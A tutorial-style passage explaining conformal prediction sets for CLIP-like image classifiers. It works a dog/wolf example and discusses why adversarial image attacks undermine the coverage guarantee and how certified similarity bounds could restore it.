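Suppose nine labelled images have scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.15, 0.27, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95, and the user wants 80% coverage. The position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so $q$ is 0.80 and the set contains every class with a probability of at least 20%. With the dog images from earlier sections, this gives:

| Image of a dog | Dog | Wolf | Set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
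| Clear | 0.993 | 0.007 | dog |
| Hard to tell from a wolf | 0.73 | 0.27 | dog, wolf |
| The same image after an attack | 0.007 | 0.993 | wolf |

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new image comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted from smallest to largest. It exceeds the eighth smallest of the nine labelled scores only if it comes ninth or tenth, a 20% probability. This doesn't depend on the model's probabilities being accurate, so the guarantee holds at any temperature.

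However, coverage is an average over all images, so 90% overall could mean 99% for dogs and 60% for lorries. It also doesn't measure whether the sets are small enough to be useful. SigLIP's raw sigmoid scores, for example, gave the sets of 568 classes mentioned earlier.

An attack breaks the assumption that the new image comes from the same source as the labelled ones. In the last row of the table, the attack shrinks the set from two classes to one and removes the correct class, so the user sees less uncertainty after the attack. At a temperature of 0.01, a class in a two-way contest drops below 20% once it trails by 0.014 in similarity, a gap that a typical attack easily produces. When sets hold a single class, coverage equals accuracy, so if an attack leaves CLIP nearly certain of its answers but right on 3% of images, coverage will not be far above 3%, whatever level the user requested.

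Computing the threshold from attacked images restores the guarantee for that attack but not for others. The prediction sets become large, because the correct class often has a tiny probability after an attack and the threshold must be loose enough to include it.

A guarantee against every attack within a budget requires a limit on how far any such attack can move the similarities. Suppose the score is the gap between the highest similarity and that of the correct class, the threshold is 0.014, and no allowed change to the image can move any similarity by more than 0.03. An attack can then widen the gap by at most 0.06, so a set of all classes within 0.074 of the highest similarity keeps its coverage. Even the clear dog image, with similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, would get a set containing both dog and wolf. PGD cannot establish the 0.03 limit, because it finds damaging changes without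 proving that there are no worse ones. A fine-tuned encoder whose similarities provably move less would allow smaller sets.
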